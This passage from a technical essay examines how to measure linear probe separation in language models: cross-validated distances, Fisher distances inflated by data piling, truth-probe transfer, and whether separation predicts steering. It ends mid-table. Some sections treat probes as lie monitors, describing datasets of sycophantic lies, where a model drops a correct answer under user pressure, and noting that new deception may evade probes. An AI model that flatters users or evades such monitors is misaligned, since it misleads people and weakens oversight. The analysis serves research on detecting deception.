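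They then estimate the difference between the two patterns on two independent parts of the data, such as two scanning runs. Each estimate is the true difference δ plus noise:

δ̂₁ = δ + ε₁ and δ̂₂ = δ + ε₂

The final step is to take the inner product of the two estimates:

δ̂₁ · δ̂₂ = δ · δ + δ · ε₂ + ε₁ · δ + ε₁ · ε₂

The noise averages to zero, so the two middle terms do too. The last term also averages to zero, because the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the other. That leaves δ · δ, the squared length of the true difference, which is zero if the patterns are the same. With more than two runs, researchers multiply the difference from each run by the average difference from the other runs, then average the results.

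Using the same data twice gives δ̂₁ · δ̂₁, and the last term becomes ε₁ · ε₁. This is a sum of squares, so it is positive and grows with each added dimension. So an ordinary distance between noisy patterns is above zero even when the true patterns are identical.

For a probe, the two patterns are the average activations of the two classes, and Σ is the covariance within the classes. With exact whitening, δ · δ is then Δ², the square of the Fisher distance, which is the largest d-prime that any linear direction can reach on the dataset. A cross-validated distance of 9 means that the best possible direction has a d′ of 3. (Diedrichsen and colleagues also divide by the number of voxels, so their values need multiplying by that number before anyone compares them with d-primes.)

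*Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that individual estimates of cross-validated distance can be negative. An estimator that averages zero for identical patterns must sometimes fall below zero. Researchers should average the estimates before taking a square root, because discarding the negative ones would bring the bias back.

Diedrichsen and colleagues also derive a formula for how much the estimate varies. With two halves that each have 250 examples per class, 400 dimensions and a known noise covariance, the standard deviation is 0.16 when the true value is 0 and 0.41 when it is 9. The latter corresponds to a d′ of 3, give or take 0.07. The cross-validated distance can therefore be fairly precise in 400 dimensions, as long as the whitening is right.

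### How much separation noise can produce

Without cross-validation, the bias can be very large at the sample sizes common in probing. Suppose the two classes have n₁ and n₂ examples, N in total, with p activation components, normal distributions and the same covariance matrix Σ. The in-sample squared distance is

D² = δ̂ᵀ S⁻¹ δ̂

where δ̂ is the observed difference between the class means and S is the pooled covariance estimate, both computed from all N examples.

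Sampling noise in δ̂ adds to D² even if Σ is known exactly. After whitening, the noise in each of the p dimensions has variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so the expected squared distance is Δ² + p(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With 500 examples per class, each dimension adds 0.004, so 400 dimensions add 1.6 and 800 add 3.2.

Estimating Σ makes this worse. The sample covariance matrix underestimates the spread in some directions by chance, and inverting it gives those directions too much weight. Allefeld and Haynes (2014), in *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA*, use a standard result on the size of this error: a matrix of summed squares and products with f degrees of freedom has an inverse that averages Σ⁻¹/(f − p − 1). For two classes f is N − 2, and S is the summed matrix divided by N − 2, so S⁻¹ is too large on average by a factor of (N − 2)/(N − p − 3). In normal data,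 the errors in the means and in the covariance are independent, so the two effects multiply:

E[D²] = (N − 2)/(N − p − 3) × (Δ² + pN/(n₁n₂))

With no true difference and 400 dimensions, this is 998/597 × 1.6, or about 2.7, and its square root gives an apparent d′ of 1.6. With 800 dimensions it is 998/197 × 3.2, or about 16, which gives an apparent d′ of 4. A probe with a d′ of 4 on its training data gets about 98% of those examples right, but this one would be at chance on new data.

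Testing the probe on new examples removes the inflation, but the result is then lower than the Fisher distance, because the probe's direction is itself a noisy estimate of the best one. For large samples, the held-out d′ of a probe built with Fisher's discriminant is roughly

Δ² √(1 − p/N) / √(Δ² + pN/(n₁n₂))

| Dimensions | True Fisher distance | In-sample d′ | Held-out d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
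| 400 | 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 6 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 800 | 3 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 800 | 6 | 14.1 | 2.6 |

A feature with a true distance of 6 in 400 dimensions and one with a true distance of 3 in 800 dimensions both have an in-sample d′ of 7.9. Held-out d′ distinguishes the two, but it also falls from 4.5 to 2.6 for an equally strong feature when the number of dimensions doubles. Held-out d′ measures how well a particular probe performs after a particular amount of training, which is what matters for a monitor, but it can be a poor measure of how well separated the activations are.

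Cross-validating the class difference removes the term pN/(n₁n₂) but leaves the error from inverting the covariance matrix, which Allefeld and Haynes correct separately. Neither step helps when there are too many dimensions for the number of examples, because the estimated covariance matrix S then has no inverse. For example, if 1,000 examples are split in half and the covariance is estimated on one half, S has no inverse at 800 dimensions, and activation vectors often have several thousand. Shrinkage makes the inversion possible, but the simple correction factor no longer applies. The very large Fisher distances that researchers have reported for language models therefore need to be checked against the number of examples and dimensions used to compute them.

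### Pattern distinctness

Allefeld and Haynes argue that classification is an unnecessary detour if nobody needs to classify single items. Besides saturating, accuracy depends on the algorithm, its settings and the amount of training data. They propose a measure of multivariate effect size that they call pattern distinctness:

D = trace(between-class covariance × Σ⁻¹)

Pattern distinctness, D, is the variance that the class difference explains, in units of the noise variance and summed over all directions. For two equally large classes that make up the whole dataset, D equals Δ²/4, the square of half the Fisher distance, so features with Fisher distances of 6 and 10 have D values of 9 and 25. Unlike d-prime, D also works for more than two classes and for quantities that vary continuously. The same kind of cross-validation gives an estimate of D that averages zero when there is no effect.

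In simulated scans with 123 voxels and a true effect with a Mahalanobis distance of 1.26, pattern distinctness detected the effect 79% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%. Classification accuracy detected it 55% of the time when the classifier used one averaged pattern per condition and run, and 53% when it used single trials. With averaged patterns, accuracy could take only nine values, and noise alone produced accuracies across that whole range.

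The result didn't carry over to real data. When Allefeld and Haynes reanalyzed brain scans of 12 people looking at animals, cars, planes and chairs, accuracy appeared to have more statistical power than pattern distinctness for detecting the object category. So we can't assume that a continuous measure is always more sensitive. The case for using the distance to describe effect size still stands, because it doesn't depend on the distance having more power in every test.

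The paper's most useful idea for robust features is probably pattern stability. The objects appeared on either the left or the right of the screen, and a brain region might distinguish cars from chairs in both positions but with unrelated patterns. A classifier trained on the left and tested on the right would reveal this. Pattern stability can reveal it without a classifier, by taking the inner product of the class differences in the two positions. If both differences have a length of 3 after whitening, their inner product is 9 when they point the same way, 4.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 when they are at right angles. The within-position distance is 9 in all three cases. In the scans, category information was partly stable across positions, most strongly in areas that include the fusiform gyrus. A probe researcher could use two datasets in place of the two positions, although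 each would need enough data for its own estimate.

### Putting the margin back into accuracy

Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy (2018), in *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG*, showed that much of accuracy's unreliability comes from discarding the classifier's scores. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of brain activity. Sixteen people viewed 92 images in two separate sessions while 306 sensors recorded these fields. The researchers averaged the repeated trials for each image into five patterns, trained classifiers on four and tested them on the fifth. To measure reliability, they correlated the dissimilarity tables from the two sessions.

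Raw accuracy was again less reliable than the distances. The AUROC would not have helped, because with one test pattern per image it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. So they weighted each prediction by its decision value, which for most of their classifiers is the distance from the decision boundary:

weighted score = average of (decision value × ½ if correct, or × −½ if wrong)

For those classifiers, this is half the average margin. Weighting brought the reliability of accuracy close to that of the distances. One classifier, Weighted Robust Distance, was slightly more reliable than the cross-validated distance, with a correlation between sessions that was 0.025 higher.

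Some algebra makes this less surprising. Take a linear classifier on whitened data whose weights w are the difference between the training means, and test it on one pattern from each class. The sum of the two margins, before any rescaling, is

(w · x₁ + b) − (w · x₂ + b) = w · (x₁ − x₂)

The threshold b cancels, so a shift that affects both patterns no longer matters. This leaves the inner product of a class difference from the training data and one from the test data, which is the cross-validated distance. For this classifier, weighting accuracy by decision values therefore gives the cross-validated distance, up to a scale factor.

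Guggenmos and colleagues also used a second reliability measure, which counts differences in the average level and scale of the two tables as errors. On this measure, however, raw accuracy generally did better than the distances, and weighting made most classifiers less reliable. They suspect this is because accuracy is bounded, while decision values can be extreme. d-prime is vulnerable to extreme scores in the same way.

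Reliability can also mislead, because a measure can repeat well from session to session by picking up the same irrelevant signal, much as a probe can reliably detect which benchmark a question came from. Of all the measures, the plain correlation distance had the highest correlation between sessions, but part of its advantage came from responses that every image evoked. After the researchers subtracted the average pattern, it was no more reliable than plain Euclidean distance.

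Whitening mattered more than the choice of measure in many of their comparisons. It raised decoding accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points and the correlation between sessions by 0.07 on average. But Ritchie and colleagues found that its effect varied widely in three other fMRI datasets, and they cite work by Charest, Kriegeskorte and Kay in which whitening reduced reliability. Whitening requires estimating a large covariance matrix, which can apparently add as much noise as whitening removes.

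The findings on reliability only partly apply to language models. A fixed model normally produces nearly the same activations each time it processes a given sentence, so there is little measurement noise to average out. The variation comes from the choice of sentences. To run a split-half test on probes, a researcher would compute the separation of many features on two independent sets of sentences and check whether the features keep their relative strengths.

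### Dividing by the total spread

Some researchers working on language models avoid inverting a covariance matrix altogether. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracks how well 35 models separate seven concepts, such as credibility and negation, at each layer. The score for a layer is

S = ‖mean of class A − mean of class B‖ / √[½ (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B)]

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all activation components. The formula looks like d-prime, but the denominator is the total spread within the classes, while d-prime uses only the spread along the direction that separates them. If the activations vary equally in p directions, S is d′/√p, so a d′ of 6 gives an S of 0.6 with 100 directions.

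When the spread is unequal, S and d-prime can disagree about which layer separates a concept better. Suppose the class means are always 6 units apart in a space of 100 dimensions:

| Spread within the classes | S | Fisher distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1 in every direction | 0.60 | 6 |
| Same, but 3 along the separating direction | 0.58 | 2 |
| Same, but 30 along one unrelated direction | 0.19 | 6 |

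S hardly changes between the first two rows, although the best achievable accuracy falls from 99.9% to 84%. In the last row, S drops by two thirds, but the classes are as easy to separate as before. Henry acknowledges that S is not guaranteed to track linear separability, and that a few dimensions dominate the total variance in language models. The paper's main finding is that S often has several peaks across a model's layers, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model, but some of these peaks may appear only because unrelated variation is smaller at those layers, not because the concept is easier to separate.

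S also has a finite-sample bias, though it is milder than the Mahalanobis distance's. Noise in the class means raises S² by N/(n₁n₂), regardless of the number of dimensions. With 250 independent examples per class, this is 0.008, so S would be about 0.09 for two classes with no true difference. A true d′ of 6 with equal spread in 4,096 directions gives a similar S. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which makes the comparison less extreme, but low values of S still need a baseline from shuffled labels. Another option is to cross-validate the squared distance in the numerator, which needs no matrix inversion.

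To get a d-prime without estimating and inverting a full covariance matrix, a researcher can compute the difference-of-means direction on one half of the data, score the other half along it, and divide the gap between the classes' mean scores by the standard deviation within classes. This requires only one variance per class. The result may be well below the Fisher distance, but it describes a probe that someone could use.

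## Truth probes on unfamiliar datasets: how d-prime changes

To test whether a feature is robust, researchers can train a probe on one dataset and use the probe's weights to score a different one. They have often done this with true and false statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built several of the datasets that later work uses, each following a template such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Some of their probes transferred well. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

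In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about "larger" separated in the opposite direction from those about "smaller". Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe can pick up a feature that accompanies truth in one dataset and falsehood in another. For example, the close association between Paris and France accompanies truth in "Paris is in France" and falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Similarly, the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave to a statement had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, probably because such features then cancel out.

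A probe that ranks the classes in the wrong order has a negative d-prime. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the AUROC on new affirmative statements was nearly perfect, but on negated statements it was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. For normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.01 corresponds to a d′ of −3.3, so these probes still separated the classes widely but scored false statements above true ones. A large d-prime on the affirmative statements would not have revealed this reversal, which disappeared in the middle layers.

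### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgments. They also made two datasets of lies. In the sycophantic dataset, the model abandons its original answer to a science question after a user with impressive credentials gives a different answer. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

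Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, which corresponds to a d′ above 2.3. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC on the two datasets of lies was about 0.55, or a d′ of about 0.2. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, or a d′ of about −0.8.

Despite these failures, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, which shows that the model has a shared direction for truth. But none of the datasets was unfamiliar to that probe, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on only a few datasets will find this direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained probes.

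They also found very narrow directions. After removing the shared directions from the activations, they trained new probes on one kind of data at a time. Each probe was highly accurate on its own kind of data and close to chance on the others. Anyone who tested such a probe only on the kind of data it was trained on could easily mistake it for a general truth detector.

Truth probes seem to transfer less well to sycophantic lies after a model is trained as a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B. The d-prime fell from 0.9 to 0.4 for Llama-70B and 0.3 for Llama-8B. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern, but only when the researchers regularized the probes more strongly.

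### The angle between two probes

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out what determines a probe's AUROC on new data. Let w be the weights of the old probe, δ the difference between the class means in the new data, and Σ the average of the two class covariances there. The probe's "signal-to-noise ratio" on the new data is

d′ = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

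which is its d-prime. If the scores in each class are normal, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), as on familiar data. Nothing in the formula depends on how well the probe separated its original classes.

No direction can have a larger d-prime on the new data than their Fisher distance, D. Some algebra from the paper shows how much of it the old probe gets:

d′ = D × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the old probe and the best probe for the new data, measured after whitening the activations. If D is 6, an old probe at 80 degrees has a d′ of 1.0 and an AUROC of 0.77. At 90 degrees it performs at chance, and at 120 degrees its d′ is −3. Transfer can therefore fail because no direction separates the new classes well, or because a good direction exists but the old probe is too far from it.

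Researchers usually compare probes by the ordinary cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which can be misleading because it treats all directions equally. Llama-70B's activations have 8,192 components, but Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 200 dimensions. Two probes can have very different weights in the other directions and still give almost the same scores.

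Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) corrects for this with the covariance matrix of the new data, Σ_tot, computed over both classes together:

MCS(w, v) = wᵀΣ_tot v / √[(wᵀΣ_tot w)(vᵀΣ_tot v)]

MCS is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same data, which is the covariance of the scores divided by the product of their standard deviations.

Now let v be the Fisher direction for the new data, with two classes of equal size. The total covariance is then Σ + δδᵀ/4, and substituting this into the definition gives

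MCS = (d′/D) × √[(1 + D²/4) / (1 + d′²/4)]

As D grows, this approaches d′/√(4 + d′²), the correlation between the old probe's scores and the true labels. A reference probe with a very large D gives nearly the same score to every example in a class, so its scores are practically equivalent to the labels.

| d′ on the new data | AUROC | MCS for large D |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.079 | −0.707 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
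| 1 | 0.760 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.894 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

AUROC and MCS both flatten out as d′ grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. MCS therefore has much the same ceiling problem as accuracy, rising by only 0.03 as d′ goes from 6 to 10.

### How well the relation holds

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested the formula on three models and 24 datasets: ten on truth and lying, six on predicting gender from text, and eight standard language benchmarks. They split each new dataset in half. They used one half to train the reference probe and compute the covariances and d-primes, and the other half to measure the AUROC of probes trained on other datasets. R² below is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for.

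| Setting | R², MCS | R², ordinary cosine | Fisher distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 | 88–478 |
| Llama-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 26–197 |
| Llama-70B, language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 42–380 |
| Llama-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 | 44–264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 | 154–2,725 |

The Llama-70B rows are for layer 33. On the truth datasets, three other layers of the model gave R² values between 0.96 and 0.99.

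These fits are strong evidence against comparing probes by ordinary cosine, but they are less impressive as predictions of transfer. If MCS is nearly the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels on one half of the data, it should agree with AUROC, which measures how well the same probe's scores match the labels on the other half. The fits mainly confirm that the separation is stable across the two halves and that the scores are close enough to normal for the formula to work.

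Most of the score distributions were close to normal. Skewness was within ±0.5 for 73% of them, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was within ±1 of the normal value for 79%. Most of the large exceptions came from the sycophancy dataset. In simulations, the line also held for clearly non-normal distributions.

Other departures from the assumptions weakened the fit more. Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance turns MCS into d′/D, which does not level off as AUROC does, and R² on the main truth data fell from 0.98 to 0.83. R² fell to 0.79 with a difference-of-means direction as the reference probe, so the formula doesn't cover one of the most popular kinds of truth probe when it is used as the reference. In simulated data, mixing tasks with Fisher distances between 0.1 and 2 gave an R² of 0.67, because the slope of the line differed between tasks.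 Mixing balanced datasets with very unbalanced ones gave 0.84, which matters for monitors that look for rare events.

### Fisher distances in the hundreds

The Fisher distances in the table are enormous. A d′ of 88 would put the threshold 44 standard deviations from each class mean. But the distances are weak evidence that these models represent truth strongly, because the researchers computed them on the same half of the data they used to fit the direction, and the activations have far more components than that half has examples.

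With this many components, a linear probe can almost always give every positive example a score of exactly 1 and every negative example a score of exactly −1, even when the labels are random. This is because n examples give only n equations, and a probe on p components has p + 1 adjustable numbers. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, call this complete data piling, because each class piles up on a single point. The variance within the classes is then zero along that direction, so the ratio that Fisher's method maximizes is not well defined.

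All ten truth datasets are in this position. The largest have about 4,000 examples and the smallest has 371, so the fitting halves range from about 2,000 examples down to fewer than 200, compared with 8,192 components. Any finite distance must then come from whatever made the covariance matrix invertible. For the Fisher direction, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte added λ = 10⁻⁶ to the matrix's diagonal. If they did the same for the distances, then

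D ≥ r/√λ = 1,000 r

where r is the length of the part of δ that lies outside the directions in which examples vary within their class. An r of just 0.1 gives a distance of at least 100. With λ = 10⁻⁸, the same data would give at least 1,000.

A distance computed this way also grows with the size of the activations, the same units problem that affects raw margins. That may be why the average distance for truth in Llama-70B rises from 123 at layer 20 to 852 at layer 65. The average for Qwen2.5-7B is 1,451, five times the figure for layer 33 of Llama-70B, but this probably doesn't mean that a model a tenth of the size represents truth five times as strongly.

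New examples do not pile up on the two points. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) therefore treats separating independent test data and separating the training data as different problems, solved by different directions. The truth probes' AUROC exceeded 0.95 on held-out data, but even an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to a d′ of only 4.4.

The inflated distances do little harm to the MCS results, because the formula only needs D to be large enough to drop out, and data piling ensures that it is. The d-prime of an old probe on the new data is not inflated, because the probe's direction came from other examples. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also argue that small Fisher distances are not a problem in their data because every D exceeds 20, but shuffled labels could well have produced distances above 20 too.

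### Readable in each dataset, lost in transfer

If Fisher distances like these can't show whether a feature is still present in new data, a simpler check is to train a second probe on that data and compare it with the old one. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, rather than whether a statement in the prompt was true. They scored each probe by how much the average quality of the answers rises as the ones it rates least reliable are discarded, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

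On questions with short answers, a small multilayer probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 when trained on the same dataset and between 0.26 and 0.46 when trained on others. On questions with long answers, it scored 0.32 when trained on the same dataset and between 0.03 and 0.12 when trained on others. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 on the short answers but was useless on the long ones.

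To see why transfer failed, Stacey and colleagues fitted a heavily regularized linear predictor of answer quality. The results for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers, are especially clear:

| Training data | Correlation on the training data | Correlation on PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.62 | −0.07 |
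| Datasets from a different task only | 0.55 | −0.09 |

The predictors that fitted their training data best failed on PubMedQA. The first row shows that correctness was still readable there, though only weakly. In the formula above, the angle had changed more than the distance. Some of the failure may also come from the labels, because an automatic measure of factual consistency graded these answers. When GPT-5 graded them for both training and testing, the multilayer probe's score rose from 0.39 to 0.69 on familiar data, and from 0.04 to 0.31 and 0.19 to 0.46 after the two shifts.

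Small differences between probes on familiar data can become large on unfamiliar data. Averaged over Llama and Gemma models, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and probes on the last layer 0.52. When the probes were trained on a different task from the one they were tested on, the scores were 0.25 and −0.05.

### Weaker representation or less information

Even a newly trained probe can score lower on new data without any fault in the model, because the inputs may contain less information about the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from some simple part of the input, which the researcher has to specify in advance. The ceiling is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. The normalized score is the share of the gap that the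 probe covers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much the true effect varies from study to study, which isn't given in the input. The probe's target was the total weight of the evidence, and the floor used only the sampling error reported for each study. In this artificial task, the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly.

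After sampling error came to dominate the data, the model still extracted about the same share of the available information, even though the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the score normalized to that range was 0.78 before the shift and 0.82 after it. The error in the model's final estimates, however, grew to 12 to 15 times its previous level. It was then more than twice that of an ideal estimator, although that estimator is given the hidden variation.

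Even a well-estimated Fisher distance can't show whether the model represents the feature less strongly or the texts give less evidence of it. The distance describes only the activations, and it would fall in either case.

For real language models, nobody can compute the ceiling exactly, but a floor requires only the text and the labels. Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements. On most of the datasets they were near chance. On the two number datasets, however, they were 97% to 99% accurate, presumably because a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. High probe accuracy within those datasets is therefore weak evidence of a representation of truth. Transfer between datasets was a better test:

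| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger numbers | Smaller numbers | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording learned from the training data didn't help, so the probes must have used something else. With the ceiling set to 1, the normalized score in the first row is 0.94. In the last row, the wording rule is always wrong, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" makes a true statement false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe was wrong almost as often, which suggests that the probe had learned something similar. Garg doesn't normalize the last two rows, because their floors are below chance. A better text classifier could raise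 the other floors, so the normalized scores are approximate.

### Labels from the new dataset

On shifted data, d-prime is a good measure of whether an old probe still carries usable information about the label, but it can't show on its own whether a low value comes from the probe's direction, the model's representation or the data. For most of the transfers described here, AUROC would rank the probes in the same order as d-prime, since few scores are near the ceiling.

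Both measures need labeled examples from the new dataset, and so does MCS if its reference probe is trained on labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that unsupervised methods might eventually supply the reference direction. Meanwhile, testing an existing probe takes far fewer labels than training a new one, because there is only one direction to evaluate. For normal scores, the standard error of d′ with n examples per class is about

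√(2/n + d′²/4n)

With 50 examples per class and a d′ of 1, the standard error of d′ is 0.21. A hundred labels are therefore enough to distinguish a probe that still works from one that is at chance or reversed. Unlabeled data isn't reliable for this, because a shift that completely reverses a probe can leave the scores in the same two clusters, with the true statements where the false ones used to be.

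## Steering vectors: does separation predict influence on behaviour?

A probe can be accurate on every dataset tested and still detect information that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the information affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Steering is the simplest way to test whether a direction influences behavior. For a behavior such as honesty, a researcher collects questions, each with one answer that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both versions, computes the difference-of-means direction δ at one layer, and adds λδ to the model's activations while it answers new questions. If steering works, a positive λ makes honest answers more likely and a negative λ makes them less likely.

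For a small push, the effect is roughly

change in answer score ≈ λ (g · δ)

The answer score is how strongly the model favors one answer over the other, and g measures how much that score changes in response to a small change in each component of the activations. Along the same direction, d-prime is ‖δ‖/σ, where σ is the spread within the classes. Unlike d-prime, the steering effect depends on g and not on σ. If two features both have a d-prime of 4, but g is parallel to δ for one and at right angles to it for the other, steering will work only for the first. Well-separated features might be easier to steer in practice, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

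### Thirty-six behaviors in one model

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether separation predicts a steering vector's influence on behaviour. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality, opinions and potentially dangerous tendencies. They built each steering vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13, and measured the change in the log-odds of the intended answer on 500 other questions.

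On average, steering moved the model toward the intended answer, but about a third of the examples moved the other way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the study, reports that the average effect on the six most steerable datasets was between 2.1 and 3.2, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by 8 to 23. On the six least steerable datasets, around half of the examples moved the wrong way.

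Braun then computed d-prime along each steering vector. Datasets with a higher d-prime tended to be easier to steer, with significant rank correlations for all three measures of success: the average effect, the share of examples that moved the wrong way, and the dataset's rank by steerability, which is the slope of the answer score as λ increases. D-prime also correlated significantly with the AUROC and with two measures of how much the score distributions overlap. Braun prefers d-prime because it still measures the gap between classes that no longer overlap. This is reasonable, but the thesis doesn't compare how well each measure predicts steering.

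Part of the correlation with the average effect may come from longer vectors changing the activations more. Braun added each steering vector at its full length, and δ appears in both d-prime and the steering effect. The vectors differed widely in length because each is an average of many differences between paired activations, and differences that point in conflicting directions cancel out. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Since the individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, the best steering vectors must have been roughly twice as long as the worst.

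In the approximation above, a longer vector makes each change larger but doesn't reverse it, so vector length can't as easily explain why some examples moved the wrong way. The correlation between d-prime and the share of examples that did is therefore better evidence that separation is related to reliable steering.

The thesis also reports d-prime along Fisher's direction, where the evidence that separation predicts steering is much weaker. A typical hard-to-steer dataset still separated completely along this direction, and d-prime along it did not correlate significantly with d-prime along the steering vector. Braun still concludes that separation predicts steering whichever direction is used to measure it. That seems too strong, because Fisher's direction was fitted to 1,000 activations with 4,096 components each and scored on the same activations, so data piling alone could explain the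 complete separation.

Changing the prompts tests more directly whether cleaner activations make steering more reliable. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which told the model to show or avoid the behavior. With these instructions, the differences between paired activations pointed in much more similar directions. For the dataset ranked 34th of 36, vectors built from small subsets of the examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the full vector under the original prompts, and 0.99 with instructions. Yet no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. Every positive example contained the same instruction, so the agreement may only reflect that shared text. Researchers can apparently make the training activations more consistent without making the behavior easier to steer.

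### No relation across fifty behaviors

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between separation and the effect of steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, writing in capital letters and impersonating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the resulting texts from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behavior. The correlation between a behavior's separation and its average score was −0.045. With 50 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relation on this measure is unlikely.

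This may be because the paper's measure of separation, like a raw margin, is not divided by the spread within the classes. The paper also defines separation inconsistently, in one place as the difference between average activations and in another as a difference between judged trait scores. The second definition would make separation a property of the example texts rather than of the activations.

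I doubt that the missing division is the whole explanation, since the undivided length of the vector was also associated with better steering in Braun's data. The choice of model is also an unlikely explanation. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets. They divided the squared distance between the class means by the total variance within the classes. This ratio is half the square of the S score that Henry used to track concepts across layers, and its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. The lowest value came from Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Bas and Novak found no relationship.

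The outcome measure is a more likely cause. Bas and Novak used the judged score after steering, not the change from the unsteered model. Suppose steering raises a model's agreeableness score from 80 to 85 and its pirate persona score from 0 to 60. Agreeableness ends with the higher score, although steering changed the pirate score far more. Steering was also often strong enough to damage the text. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behavior in the prompt instead.

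The variety of behaviors could also hide a relation. Billa (2026) encountered this problem in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* with a different predictor, the share of prompts for which applying the model's output layer directly to a middle layer's activations gives the correct next word. Across five concept families with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the predictor's correlation with steerability was 0.18 and not significant. Across 24 families with two answers each and matched templates, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on the model.

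A fair test would compute d-prime for each of the 50 behaviors and compare it with how much steering changes the score from its unsteered value, using steering strengths that leave the text fluent. Until someone runs this test, the result is stronger evidence against using raw separation to predict judged scores than against using d-prime.

### Using d-prime to choose a layer

The effect of a steering vector depends on the layer where it is added, and finding a good layer usually takes many trial runs. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether d-prime could replace most of this search, using five behaviors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They compared a full search of 22 layers at five strengths (110 runs per behavior) with two shorter searches. One tried only the layer with the highest d-prime (5 runs), and the other tried the three layers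 with the highest d-prime and kept the best (15 runs).

The table shows the median share of the full search's improvement that each shortcut achieved. For open-ended text, the researchers built the steering vectors in three ways.

| Activations used to build the vector | Highest d′ only | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
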